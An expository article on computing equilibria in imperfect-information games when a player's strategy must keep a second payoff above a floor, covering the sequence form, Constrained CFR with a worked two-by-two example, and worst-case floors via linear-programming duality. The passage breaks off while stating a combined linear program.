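# Safe strategy sets in imperfect-information games: seeking equilibrium under a floor on a second payoff

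## Hidden information, equilibrium and a second payoff

A game has imperfect information when a player must sometimes move without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker is the standard example, since players can't see each other's cards, and auctions, negotiations and security patrols have the same structure. When two players have directly opposed interests, game theorists usually solve such a game by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. This assumes that a single number, the payoff, captures everything a player wants, which is often false. A robot, for example, should finish its task but also avoid harming itself or the people around it. One way to handle the second concern is to leave the payoff unchanged and allow the player only strategies that keep the second quantity above a set level. These strategies form the player's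 safe set. Restricting a player to a safe set can change the equilibrium, the difficulty of computing it and the player's payoff. The size of these changes depends on exactly what it means to keep the second quantity above the level.

### Game trees and what players can see

The extensive form represents a sequential game as a tree. Each node is a point where a player or chance moves, each branch is a possible move, and each leaf is an ending with a payoff for each player. Chance moves with known probabilities, as when a dealer shuffles and deals. The tree represents hidden information by grouping nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart into an information set. That player has the same moves available at every node in the set and must choose them with the same probabilities.

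Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, uses Kuhn poker as a small example. A dealer gives each of two players one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. Each player antes $1, and the game allows a single bet of $1. A first player who holds the queen faces either a jack or a king. These are two nodes with opposite results at a showdown, but they lie in one information set. Each player has six such sets. If the dealer also told the first player what the opponent held, the tree would keep its shape, but each of the first player's information sets would split in two.

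Nearly all of the theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they once knew, including their own earlier moves. Every node in an information set must therefore follow the same history of that player's own moves. Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2019), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, remark that every sequential game humans play satisfies this assumption. Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016), in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*, note that without perfect recall an equilibrium need not exist, and the strategy with the best worst case is NP-hard to compute (no efficient method is likely to exist) and may involve irrational probabilities.

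### Three ways to write down a strategy

A pure strategy fixes one move at every information set. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one at random before the game and then follows it. Mixed strategies are hard to work with because the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two moves each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets.

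A behavioural strategy is far shorter to write down than a mixed strategy. It gives a separate distribution over moves at each information set, and the player randomises on reaching that set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each ending with the same probability, and vice versa.

Behavioural strategies have a defect of their own, though, and it matters a great deal for safe sets. In a tree from von Stengel's lecture slides, *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, player 1 chooses L or R and, after R, may later get to choose U or V. One leaf pays 10, and it contributes

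10 · Y(a) · X(R) · Y(p) · X(U)

to the expected payoff, where the X's are player 1's move probabilities and the Y's are player 2's. Two of player 1's own probabilities multiply each other, so the payoff is not linear in them. Suppose player 1 compares a strategy with X(R) = X(U) = 1 to one with X(R) = X(U) = 0. As far as player 1's moves go, the first reaches the leaf with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. A coin toss between the two strategies reaches it half the time. Averaging the move probabilities gives X(R) = X(U) = ½, which reaches it only a quarter of the time.

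The sequence form removes the product by replacing it with a single variable. Instead of storing X(R) and X(U), player 1 stores x(RU), the probability of making both moves, and does the same for every other sequence of player 1's moves. The empty sequence has probability 1, and the other entries must satisfy x(L) + x(R) = 1 and x(RU) + x(RV) = x(R). The leaf now contributes 10 · x(RU) · y(ap), which is linear in player 1's variables once player 2's are fixed. To play the game, player 1 recovers the move probability by division, X(U) = x(RU)/x(R). Perfect recall makes this valid because every node in the information set follows the same sequence of player 1's moves.

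Summing over all leaves, with chance probabilities multiplied into the payoffs, gives an expected payoff of xᵀAy, where x and y are the two players' vectors of sequence probabilities and A is a matrix of payoffs. The expression multiplies each entry of A by the matching entries of x and y, then adds the results. Von Stengel proposed the sequence form, whose size grows only linearly with the size of the game tree, under that name in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996). The Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii had devised an equivalent construction in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades, as von Stengel recounts in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (1999).

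Davis and colleagues place their constraints on sequence-form strategies because payoffs and the chance of reaching a given point in the game are both linear in that form. A second quantity has its own matrix B over the same sequences, and its expected value is xᵀBy. For a fixed opponent strategy y, requiring xᵀBy to be at least some number cuts the space of strategies along a flat plane. The remaining set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and most of the efficient methods for solving games rely on convexity. If strategies are written as behavioural probabilities, the same requirement can cut along a curved surface and leave a set that is not convex.

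### Value and equilibrium

The smallest game of imperfect information has two moves: one player picks a row of a table, and the other picks a column without seeing the row. In the game's tree, the second player's two nodes form a single information set. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) shows how to convert such a tree into a two-by-two table. A simultaneous-move game is therefore an imperfect-information game, and its sequence-form strategies are ordinary mixed strategies.

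The running example is a game of this kind. The row player, who will later face restrictions and so goes by the name of restricted player, has the main payoff matrix

A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]].

The game is zero-sum, so the opponent loses whatever the restricted player gains. Let p be the probability that the restricted player picks row 1. The expected main payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against column 1 and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column 2. A hostile opponent will pick the column with the lower payoff. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the restricted player's worst-case payoff is highest where they cross, at p = 0.4, where both equal 0.2. Because A is symmetric, the opponent's calculation uses the same two expressions. An opponent who picks column 1 with probability 0.4 holds the restricted player to an expected payoff of 0.2 whichever row is played.

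The restricted player can thus guarantee 0.2, and the opponent can prevent anything more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in a finite zero-sum game:

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game. If one player's strategy guarantees at least this value and the other's concedes at most this value, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same main payoffs, as Nash pointed out in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), though in other games they may not. The second payoff can still differ between equilibria, for example when two rows of A are identical but the corresponding rows of B are not.

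A strategy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case expected payoff. Always playing row 1 risks a payoff of −1, so its exploitability is 1.2. Choosing a row by a fair coin toss guarantees at least 0 on average, so its exploitability is 0.2.

Larger games need a computer, and the basic tool is linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. In the running example, the problem is to choose p and v to maximise v subject to 3p − 1 ≥ v, 1 − 2p ≥ v and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. Every linear program has a dual, and when both have feasible solutions their optimal values are equal. The opponent's problem is the dual of the restricted player's, so the minimax theorem follows directly. The link between games and linear programming dates from the beginning of linear programming. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von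 Stengel, 2022) recounts that when George Dantzig explained his first ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality.

With the sequence form, the same program solves any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, and its size is linear in the size of the tree. Sequence probabilities must satisfy linear constraints, so a sequence-form game is already a game over a restricted set of strategies. Abraham Charnes studied zero-sum games with such constraints in 1953, well before anyone applied them to trees. Each further linear constraint on x, such as a limit on some risk, adds one row to the program.

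The zero-sum assumption matters because it allows an equilibrium to be computed in polynomial time. The problem is hard for two players with general payoffs and for three or more players, as *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports. In the basic setting the opponent cares only about A. If the opponent also cared about the second payoff, the game would become one of these hard cases.

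### Learning an equilibrium

When a game is so large that linear programs become too slow, the usual approach is to let two simulated players learn by playing each other. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned over all the rounds by playing the best fixed strategy. If both players of a zero-sum game have average regret below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which reduces regret separately at each information set. For each move at a set, the algorithm adds up how much better that move would have done than the current strategy in each round, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would have let the player reach that set if it had tried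 to. In the next round, the player chooses moves with probability proportional to their accumulated positive regret, or at random if no move has any. A player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, so keeping regret low at each set keeps the total low. Average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

The running example has one information set per player. If both players start with fair coins, row 1 would have earned 0.5 and row 2 would have earned 0, against an actual average of 0.25, so the restricted player switches entirely to row 1. By the same reasoning, the opponent switches entirely to column 2. In the next round the restricted player loses 1, whereas row 2 would have gained 1, so the probability of row 1 drops to one eighth. This probability can keep swinging from round to round, but its average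 settles at 0.4.

The method scales well. Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified version of limit hold'em with about 1.65 × 10¹² states in under 14 days on four processors. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant, CFR+, to essentially solve the full game, which has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states by the count in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). But the update uses only the main payoff, and its guarantee applies only to that payoff.

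### The side payoff and the floor

In one example from work on security games, a patroller tries to intercept someone crossing an area and must usually be back at base when the shift ends. Interceptions are the main payoff, and returning to base is the second. Because moves sometimes fail, no useful patrol can guarantee a return every time. The earlier work subtracted a penalty from the main payoff whenever the patroller finished elsewhere. Davis and colleagues, who reuse the example, object that the two objectives rarely share a scale. It is hard to say how many interceptions one missed return is worth, so people end up choosing the weights by trial and error. They prefer to bound the probability of a missed return directly. A bound also requires a number, but the person responsible for the patrol can at least say what returning "nine times in ten" means.

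In general, the side payoff is a second quantity with expected value xᵀBy, and the floor θ is the lowest acceptable level for it. The patroller's side payoff is 1 for finishing at base and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of finishing there, and θ is 0.9. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, also applies the word "floor" to the worst-case main payoff of a poker player who experiments to learn about an opponent.

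The patroller's case has a convenient feature, which is that the chance of getting back depends only on the patroller's own route and on luck. The running example lacks it on purpose. Its side payoff is

B = [[0, 1], [1, 0.5]],

with rows again for the restricted player, so that each combination of moves yields two numbers:

| | Opponent plays column 1 | Opponent plays column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | main 2, side 0 | main −1, side 1 |
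| Row 2 | main −1, side 1 | main 1, side 0.5 |

The cell with the highest main payoff has the lowest side payoff, which is the sort of conflict that makes a floor worth having.

In the unrestricted equilibrium, each player picks the first option with probability 0.4. The restricted player's expected side payoff is then 0.4 · 0 + 0.6 · 1 = 0.60 against column 1 and 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.70 against column 2. The opponent plays column 1 with probability 0.4 and column 2 with probability 0.6, so the equilibrium side payoff is 0.4 · 0.60 + 0.6 · 0.70 = 0.66 on average. A floor on this expected value does not guarantee that level in every play, because both players pick their first option in 16 percent of plays and the side payoff is then zero.

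The 0.66 also depends on the opponent continuing to play its equilibrium strategy. At equilibrium the opponent loses exactly 0.2 whichever column it plays, so it can switch permanently to column 1 without losing more, and the side payoff then falls to 0.60. If the restricted player notices the switch and plays its best reply, which is row 1 every time, it earns a main payoff of 2 but the side payoff falls to 0.

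Suppose the floor is 0.65. The equilibrium strategy gives a second payoff of 0.66 against the opponent's equilibrium strategy but only 0.60 in the worst case, so whether it is safe depends on which opponent strategies the floor has to hold against. Definitions of "safe" differ because of this gap. Some authors avoid the problem by limiting only what the restricted player controls. Others require the floor to hold in the worst case or only in equilibrium, and still others check it at every decision or replace it with a penalty.

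## Limits on the player's own strategy

The gap between 0.66 and 0.60 disappears if the opponent cannot affect the side payoff, as with the patroller's return to base. The expected side payoff xᵀBy is then the same for every opponent strategy y and reduces to bᵀx, where b is a vector with one number for each of the restricted player's sequences. A floor on it, bᵀx ≥ θ, is an own-strategy limit, because whether a strategy meets it does not depend on what the opponent does.

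In the running example the opponent does affect the side payoff, so a designer who wants an own-strategy limit has to use a stand-in for it. Only row 1 can produce a side payoff of zero, so the designer might score row 1 as 0 and row 2 as 1 in both columns, which gives an expected score of 1 − p, and keep the floor at 0.65. The safe set is then every p from 0 to 0.35, and the unrestricted equilibrium strategy, p = 0.4, lies just outside it. Inside the safe set the opponent's best reply is always column 1, so the restricted player gets 3p − 1, which reaches its maximum of 0.05 at p = 0.35. Without the limit the player could guarantee 0.2, so the limit lowers the guaranteed payoff by 0.15.

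### Why a limit and not a weight

The alternative is to weight the second quantity and add it to the main payoff. Davis and colleagues recount that researchers have used such weights to make poker programs favor particular moves and to balance cost against risk in security games, but they object that a good weight is hard to find. The running example shows that a good weight may not exist at all.

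Suppose the designer drops the limit and instead subtracts w from the payoff for each use of row 1. The restricted player then maximises its worst-case main payoff minus wp. Up to p = 0.4, the worst-case main payoff rises by 3 for each unit of p. The best choice is therefore p = 0.4 for any w below 3, the same as without the penalty, and p = 0 for any w above 3. At exactly w = 3, every p from 0 to 0.4 ties. A designer tuning w by hand would see the strategy jump from p = 0.4, which is too risky, to p = 0, which is needlessly cautious, and would never see p = 0.35. The strategy jumps because the worst-case payoff in a finite game consists of straight segments, and a fixed weight selects the end of a segment unless there is an exact tie. Larger games have more segments and usually smaller jumps, but the level that a designer wants can still fall between the ends of a segment.

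A hard limit involves judgement too, because somebody has to choose the floor of 0.65. The limit rules out a strategy that falls just short of the floor and gives no credit for safety above it. Its advantage is that the designer states an acceptable level and the computation gives the shadow price, the rate at which the main payoff falls as the floor rises. Here that rate is 3. Raising the floor by 0.01 lowers the highest permitted p by 0.01, which reduces the main payoff by 0.03. A designer who finds this rate absurd can still move the floor.

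Hard limits of this kind were already familiar in planning problems with a single decision-maker, and security researchers had applied them to games without a sequence of moves. Davis and colleagues extended them to large sequential games with hidden information in a paper first released as a preprint in 2018.

### The restricted game still has a value

Their problem is to

maximise over x the minimum over y of xᵀAy, subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, k,

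where x is a sequence-form strategy and each fᵢ is a convex function of it. A floor bᵀx ≥ θ fits this form with f(x) = θ − bᵀx. In the running example, f(x) = p − 0.35.

A bound on the probability of a bad outcome is a linear limit of the same kind. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the chance probabilities along the path, the restricted player's sequence probability and the opponent's sequence probability. The probability of a bad outcome is the sum of these products over the bad leaves. If the opponent's moves do not affect which outcomes are bad, the opponent's probabilities sum to one and drop out, leaving a weighted sum of entries of x.

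For the patroller, the risk is the probability of ending somewhere other than the base. It is a sum over every location and move at the last time step, where each term is the probability of being at that location and choosing that move, multiplied by the chance that the move leaves the patroller away from the base. For example, if a patroller next to the base steps toward it and the step fails one time in ten, that sequence adds a tenth of its own probability to the risk. The total must stay below a chosen bound, such as 0.1. The functions fᵢ can also be nonlinear, as in a cap on the distance between the player's strategy and a trusted one, as long as they are convex.

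The minimax theorem still holds under these limits because it does not require the full set of strategies. It requires a payoff that is linear in each player's strategy, and strategy sets that are convex, closed and bounded. Each player's set must also stay the same whatever the other player does. Convex limits on x preserve these conditions, since a mixture of two safe strategies is safe and no choice of y makes a safe x unsafe. The restricted game therefore has a single value, regardless of whether the maximum or the minimum is taken first.

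In the running example's equilibrium, the restricted player plays p = 0.35 and the opponent always plays column 1. The restricted player cannot move further toward row 1, and the opponent would concede 0.3 instead of 0.05 by switching columns. The limit applies to only one player, but it also changes the opponent's strategy. Without it, the opponent would play column 1 with probability 0.4.

### Constrained CFR step by step

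Limits are harder to add to counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) than to a linear program, because CFR treats each information set separately. A limit on total risk connects the sets, since the risk a patroller may take at one location depends on how much it takes elsewhere. Earlier large-scale methods could handle only limits that applied to one decision at a time.

Davis and colleagues get around this with an algorithm they call Constrained CFR. They first move the limits into the objective, using a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each limit:

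max over x of min over y and λ of xᵀAy − Σ λᵢ fᵢ(x).

The multiplier λᵢ penalises strategies that break limit i. For such a strategy, fᵢ(x) is positive and a large enough λᵢ makes the objective arbitrarily low, so the maximising player will avoid that strategy. If a strategy is strictly within the limit, the minimising λᵢ is zero and the term vanishes. As long as at least one strategy meets all the limits, the new problem has the same solution as the original one.

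The algorithm starts from arbitrary strategies and repeats four steps.

1. The opponent updates its strategy with ordinary CFR. The added term does not contain y, so this update stays exactly as it was.
2. Each multiplier moves in proportion to the latest overshoot. The new λᵢ is the old one plus α·fᵢ(x), where α is a step size. If the result falls below 0 or above a cap β, the algorithm sets it to 0 or β.
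3. The restricted player works through its information sets from the end of the game to the beginning. For each move it computes the usual counterfactual value, then subtracts each λᵢ multiplied by the rate at which that move's sequence raises fᵢ. These adjusted values go into the usual regret update.
4. Each player adds its new strategy to a running average.

Because the third step works backward, a limit on the whole game can affect individual decisions. The adjusted value of an information set counts toward the value of the moves that lead to it. A patroller who wanders far from base early in the shift incurs no immediate penalty, but the penalty for failing to return by the last step lowers the value of wandering off. The extra memory required grows only with the number of limits.

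In the running example, row 1 raises f at a rate of 1 and row 2 does not affect it. Against an opponent who plays column 1, row 1 has an adjusted value of 2 − λ and row 2 has a value of −1. While λ is below 3, row 1 has the higher value, so the player shifts toward it. Once p exceeds 0.35, λ starts to rise. When λ exceeds 3, row 2 has the higher value, so p falls, and λ eventually falls too. If the cap is above 3, then over many rounds the average p approaches 0.35 and the average λ approaches 3, the shadow price found earlier.

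The guarantees cover only the average strategy. In a single round, p can lie well outside the safe set, so someone who stops the algorithm and deploys the latest strategy has no assurance that it is safe. The averaging must also be done in sequence form, because averaging move probabilities can change the risk, as in von Stengel's tree.

### Guarantees and the choice of cap

After T rounds, the worst-case main payoff of the restricted player's average strategy falls short of the restricted game's value by at most

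4(Δ_u + kβF)·M·√n / √T + 2R.

Here Δ_u is the range of the main payoff, k is the number of limits, F bounds how steeply they can change, and n is the largest number of moves at any information set. M is a game-dependent constant, at most the number of information sets. R is the average regret of the multipliers, meaning how much worse they did than the best fixed multipliers up to β. With a suitable step size, R also shrinks as 1/√T, so the whole bound is O(1/√T), the same rate as for ordinary CFR. Making the bound ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many rounds.

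The average strategy can also exceed the limits. Davis and colleagues prove that, for any cap β on the penalty for breaking a limit, the excess falls at the same 1/√T rate to a remainder of at most Δ_u/β. The remainder exists because a player who gains enough from breaking a limit will do so even at the maximum penalty.

The residue vanishes if β exceeds the optimal multiplier λ*, provided that a finite λ* exists. Slater's condition, a standard way to ensure this, requires a strategy that meets every limit and satisfies the nonlinear ones strictly. For linear limits like the patroller's, it is enough that some patrol meets them.

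The running example shows how loose the general bound can be. The main payoff ranges from −1 to 2, so Δ_u is 3, and a cap of 2 bounds the overshoot at 1.5, even though a probability cannot overshoot by more than 1. The actual overshoot is 0.05, because a cap of 2 is too low to move the player away from p = 0.4. The general bound guarantees an overshoot of at most 0.05 only if the cap is at least 60, but any cap above 3 removes the overshoot entirely. A cap of exactly 3 is not enough, since the player then loses nothing by moving from 0.35 to 0.4.

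Setting the cap β too high weakens the guarantee on speed, because β appears in the numerator of the payoff bound. A designer who can tolerate a small violation can work out β from the general bound. Otherwise, β must be above λ*, which is usually unknown. In that case, Davis and colleagues suggest running the algorithm for a while with an arbitrary cap and checking the average multiplier. If it is close to β, the cap is too low, and the designer doubles it and runs the algorithm again.

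The algorithm converges even when no strategy meets all the limits, because capping each multiplier at β is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of β times the total overshoot. The average strategy then approaches the smallest possible total overshoot, up to the residue Δ_u/β. Capping the sum of the multipliers would penalize the largest single overshoot instead. Convergence without a feasible strategy is convenient when the limits come from noisy data, but awkward for safety, since the algorithm returns a strategy even when none is safe. The doubling test doesn't help, because the average multiplier will keep climbing to the cap however often the designer doubles the cap, so the designer has to check the final strategy against the limits.

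By the same equivalence, limits and weights are more alike than they first appeared. Constrained CFR does use a penalty, but only on the part beyond the limit. In the running example, a penalty of 4 on every use of row 1 drives p to 0, whereas a penalty of 4 on the excess over 0.35 leaves p at exactly 0.35. The second penalty works equally well at 5 or 50, so it doesn't need precise tuning.

### The transit game

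Davis and colleagues tested the algorithm on the transit game from *Combining Compact Representation and Incremental Generation in Large Games with Sequential Strategies* (2015), by Bošanský, Jiang and colleagues. An evader tries to cross a grid from left to right while a patroller tries to meet it. A grid of size w is 2w squares long and w squares wide, and the game lasts 2w + 4 time steps. Players can move in eight directions, and each move fails with probability 0.1. The evader loses 1 for each encounter with the patroller, gains 1 for reaching the far side and loses 0.02 for each time step before it escapes. The patroller receives the negative of this total. Each side sees only its own moves and position. The constraint limits missed returns to base.

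A player that remembered its whole route would face an enormous game tree. Bošanský and colleagues count more than two million states for one player on a 3-by-6 grid, the smallest they tested. They avoid this by describing a strategy as a flow of probability through positions and times, which discards the route. This loses little because the players learn nothing about each other along the way and the payoff is a sum over individual steps. The risk limit remains linear in this description because it depends only on the patroller's final position.

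Forgetting the route breaks perfect recall, which the usual convergence proof for CFR relies on. Lisý, Davis and Bowling (2016), in *Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Sequential Security Games*, argued that games of this type belong to a class where CFR still converges, and adapted the faster variant CFR+ to them. Constrained CFR builds on their version. However, according to a footnote to the theorem that places these games in the class, the claim does not hold as stated. For the transit game, the comparison with an exact solver is therefore better evidence than the theory.

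On the size-8 grid, with 16 by 8 squares and 20 time steps, Davis and colleagues ran 100,000 iterations for each of several risk bounds. Every resulting strategy had a risk within 0.001 of its bound and an exploitability within 0.001 of the linear program's solution. They kept the step size at 1 throughout and found they didn't need the cap on the multiplier in practice, although the proofs rely on it.

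Constrained CFR's speed advantage over the linear program grew with the size of the game. At w = 6, where a strategy has about 6,000 entries, Constrained CFR could save a good deal of time with a small loss of precision. From w = 8 upward, the linear program was clearly slower, even when Constrained CFR had to reach a precision of 0.001. At w = 10, with about 25,000 entries, the linear program took more than ten times as long as a high-precision run of Constrained CFR.

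The two methods had different accuracy targets, since the commercial solver worked to a tolerance of one in a million. Davis and colleagues tried loosening this tolerance, but that made the solver slower. More importantly, 25,000 entries is tiny compared with the poker games that made CFR well known, so the experiment shows a favourable trend but not that the algorithm works at that scale. The absolute run times are also out of date. *GPU-CFR* (2026), for example, speeds up ordinary CFR 80-fold by compiling the game to run on graphics processors. Constrained CFR adds only one subtraction per move to the update, so much of that speedup should carry over.

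### Why double-oracle methods lose their advantage

Without a risk limit, double-oracle methods were known to solve the transit game faster than linear programming. They first solve a small version of the game in which each player has only a few strategies. They then search the full game for each player's best response to the other's current strategy and add these responses to the small game. They repeat this until neither player can find a better response. If a few strategies suffice for an equilibrium, the method doesn't have to build the rest of the game.

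Without a limit on the player's strategy, some pure strategy is always a best response, so finding one takes little computation. Bošanský and colleagues do it in a single pass through the player's states, choosing the best move in each. With a limit, this method no longer works because the best response may have to be mixed. Finding it requires a linear program about as large as the one for the whole game. In the running example, the best safe reply to column 1 is to play row 1 with probability 0.35, which earns 0.05. Always playing row 1 is unsafe, and always playing row 2 earns −1.

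Davis and colleagues left double-oracle methods out of their comparison for this reason. Their argument holds for the patroller, but the evader's strategy has no limits, so the evader still has pure best responses. A hybrid that adds evader routes one at a time and solves a linear program only for the patroller might have been a stronger baseline than the plain linear program.

### Limits as a model of the opponent

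Limits can also represent what one player knows about another. In poker, a player sees the opponent's bets but usually sees their cards only at a showdown. Learning from showdowns alone is biased because it leaves out every hand that ended in a fold. Davis and colleagues instead used the observations to limit the opponent's possible strategies. Each limit keeps the probability of a betting sequence, or of a particular showdown, within a confidence interval around its observed frequency. Solving the game under these limits gives a strategy that does well against any opponent who fits the data.

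The experiment used Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. The data came from a player who chose at random among all moves except folding. With 99 percent confidence intervals, the resulting strategy beat the equilibrium payoff on average after fewer than 100 observed games, and in all ten runs after fewer than 200. Narrower intervals gave erratic and often poor results at first but improved faster as the data grew. At every confidence level, the payoff approached that of a perfect counter-strategy. The limits usually contradicted each other slightly, so the experiment also tested how the algorithm handles limits that no strategy can meet, with many limits at once rather than the single limit in the transit game.

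### Extensions and rivals

By 2018, accelerated methods could also solve the Lagrangian problem, and in theory faster than CFR, because their error shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Davis and colleagues preferred CFR because its bound grows more slowly with the size of the game. The constant M in that bound is at most the number of information sets and often closer to the square root of that number, while the best bounds for accelerated methods grow at least with the square of the number. CFR also works well with random sampling, so it doesn't have to visit the whole tree in every round. Sampling and the other standard improvements to CFR apply to Constrained CFR without changes.

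The most direct response came two months after the preprint, when Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018) showed in *Composability of Regret Minimizers* how to build learning algorithms for complicated strategy sets from algorithms for simple ones. They criticised Constrained CFR for needing repeated runs to find a large enough cap and offered two alternatives.

An earlier version of Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) offers an alternative that, like Constrained CFR, penalises violations, but fixes the penalty in advance from the size of the losses and the width of the strategy set. This removes the search for a cap but requires a very large penalty, which they acknowledge makes learning harder. The method also satisfies the limit only on average and in the long run. It is therefore only a modest improvement on Constrained CFR, since a designer who accepts a small violation can calculate a cap for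 that algorithm in advance too. The published version, *Regret Circuits*, drops the criticism of Constrained CFR and presents it as a special case of its own construction.

The other alternative from Farina and colleagues is a bigger departure. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes a strategy without regard to the limits, and the nearest safe strategy then replaces it. In the running example, a proposal of p = 0.5 becomes p = 0.35. The feedback to the learning algorithm includes a penalty for the distance moved, so that later proposals stay closer to the safe set. This penalty at most doubles the size of the losses. Every strategy used during learning is safe, which matters a great deal if the player has to act while it learns. However, finding the nearest safe strategy in a large game is itself an optimisation problem, and the algorithm must solve one in every round. Farina and colleagues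 left it to future experiments to show whether the method needs few enough rounds to make up for this extra computation.

*Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) later addressed the reliance on averages in a different way. It covers two-player zero-sum games whose strategy sets have flat sides, as a safe set does when all its limits are linear. Its method brings the latest strategy close to equilibrium, not just the average. But the method depends on computing best responses, and under a limit each of these can require solving a large linear program, as in double-oracle methods.

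Constrained CFR is built on a Lagrangian, with one learning process for the strategy and another for the multipliers. This method is still used for other kinds of constraints. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a mediator recommends moves to several players to serve its own goal. The constraints, which are linear in the probabilities of the recommendations, require that no player gain by disobeying. The mediator again runs two regret-minimising algorithms side by side.

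### When the opponent matters after all

No algorithm can correct for a badly chosen stand-in for the side payoff. In the running example, p = 0.35 gives a true side payoff of 0.65 against column 1 and 0.675 against column 2, so the floor of 0.65 holds against both. But the limit p ≤ 0.35 also permits p = 0, and a player who always chooses row 2 gets a side payoff of only 0.5 against column 2. Row 2 is perfectly safe according to the stand-in, but its true side payoff depends on the column. The optimum met the floor only because maximizing the main payoff raised p to the limit. With a different main payoff matrix, the optimum under the same limit could have been row 2, which falls below the floor against column 2.

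## A floor that holds against every opponent

The stand-in let row 2 through because it took no account of the opponent's column. A stricter approach applies the floor to the true side payoff and requires it to hold whatever the opponent does. The safe set is then

{x : min over y of xᵀBy ≥ θ},

where y ranges over all of the opponent's strategies. This is a worst-case floor. A player who stays in this set doesn't have to predict the opponent or know what it wants. Even an opponent who abandons the main game to attack the side payoff cannot push its expected value below θ.

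In the running example, the expected side payoff is 1 − p against column 1 and 0.5 + 0.5p against column 2, where p is again the probability of row 1. A mixture of columns gives a value between the two, so checking each column is enough. A floor of 0.65 requires p ≤ 0.35 against column 1 and p ≥ 0.30 against column 2, so the safe set is the interval from 0.30 to 0.35. The upper end is the same as under the stand-in, but the lower end is new and excludes the strategy of always choosing row 2.

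Within this interval, the main payoff is at most 0.05 against column 1 and at least 0.30 against column 2. The opponent therefore always plays column 1, and the restricted player does best at p = 0.35, with a main payoff of 0.05. This is the same solution as under the stand-in, and its payoff is 0.15 below the unrestricted value.

The floor can go only a little higher, to 2/3. As p rises, the side payoff falls against column 1 and rises against column 2, so the worst case is highest where the two are equal, at p = 1/3, and both are then 2/3. Only that strategy meets a floor of 2/3. An opponent who plays column 1 with probability 1/3 holds the expected side payoff to 2/3 on either row. In any game, the highest floor that some strategy can meet is the value of the game with B as its payoff matrix, so a designer can find it without using A.

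*Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024) plots sets of this kind, called "safe spaces", for a 3 × 3 game. As the threshold rises, their corners move in straight lines and converge on the strategies with the best worst case. In the running example, once the floor is at least 0.5, each further increase of 0.01 raises the lower end of the interval by 0.02 and lowers the upper end by 0.01.

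### From every opponent to a short list of inequalities

Checking the opponent's pure strategies one by one works for a two-column table, but a sequential game has far too many. Linear-programming duality gives a much shorter test.

The opponent's sequence-form strategies are the vectors y with Fy = f and y ≥ 0. F has one row for the empty sequence, where f is 1, and one for each information set, where f is 0. For a fixed x, the worst case is the solution of a linear program:

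minimise (Bᵀx)ᵀy subject to Fy = f, y ≥ 0.

Its dual has one variable for each row of F:

maximise fᵀq subject to Fᵀq ≤ Bᵀx.

The floor holds exactly when some vector q satisfies

Fᵀq ≤ Bᵀx and fᵀq ≥ θ.

To see that such a q is sufficient, take any opponent strategy y. Since y has no negative entries,

xᵀBy ≥ (Fᵀq)ᵀy = qᵀFy = fᵀq ≥ θ.

Conversely, if the floor holds, the minimum in the first program is at least θ. The two programs have the same optimal value, so the best q also gives a value of at least θ.

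In this best q, the entry for an information set is the lowest side payoff that the opponent can bring about from there onward, weighted by the probability that chance and the restricted player's choices allow play to reach that set. The first entry, fᵀq, is the worst case for the whole game. In Kuhn poker, q has seven entries and the test has 14 inequalities.

All these inequalities are linear in x and q together, so the pairs (x, q) that satisfy them form a set with flat sides. Dropping q projects this set onto the space of strategies, and the projection also has flat sides. The safe set is therefore a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Guo uses the same duality argument for a floor on the main payoff, which is the case B = A. Since the safe set is convex and does not depend on the opponent's play, the restricted game still has a single value, as it did under an own-strategy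 limit.

### One program, two opponents

The worst case of the main payoff can go through the same conversion, with its own dual vector r. If Ex = e and x ≥ 0 describe the restricted player's sequence-form strategies, the full program is

maximise fᵀr over x, r and q
subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0,
Fᵀr ≤ Aᵀx,
Fᵀq ≤ Bᵀx,
fᵀq ≥ θ.

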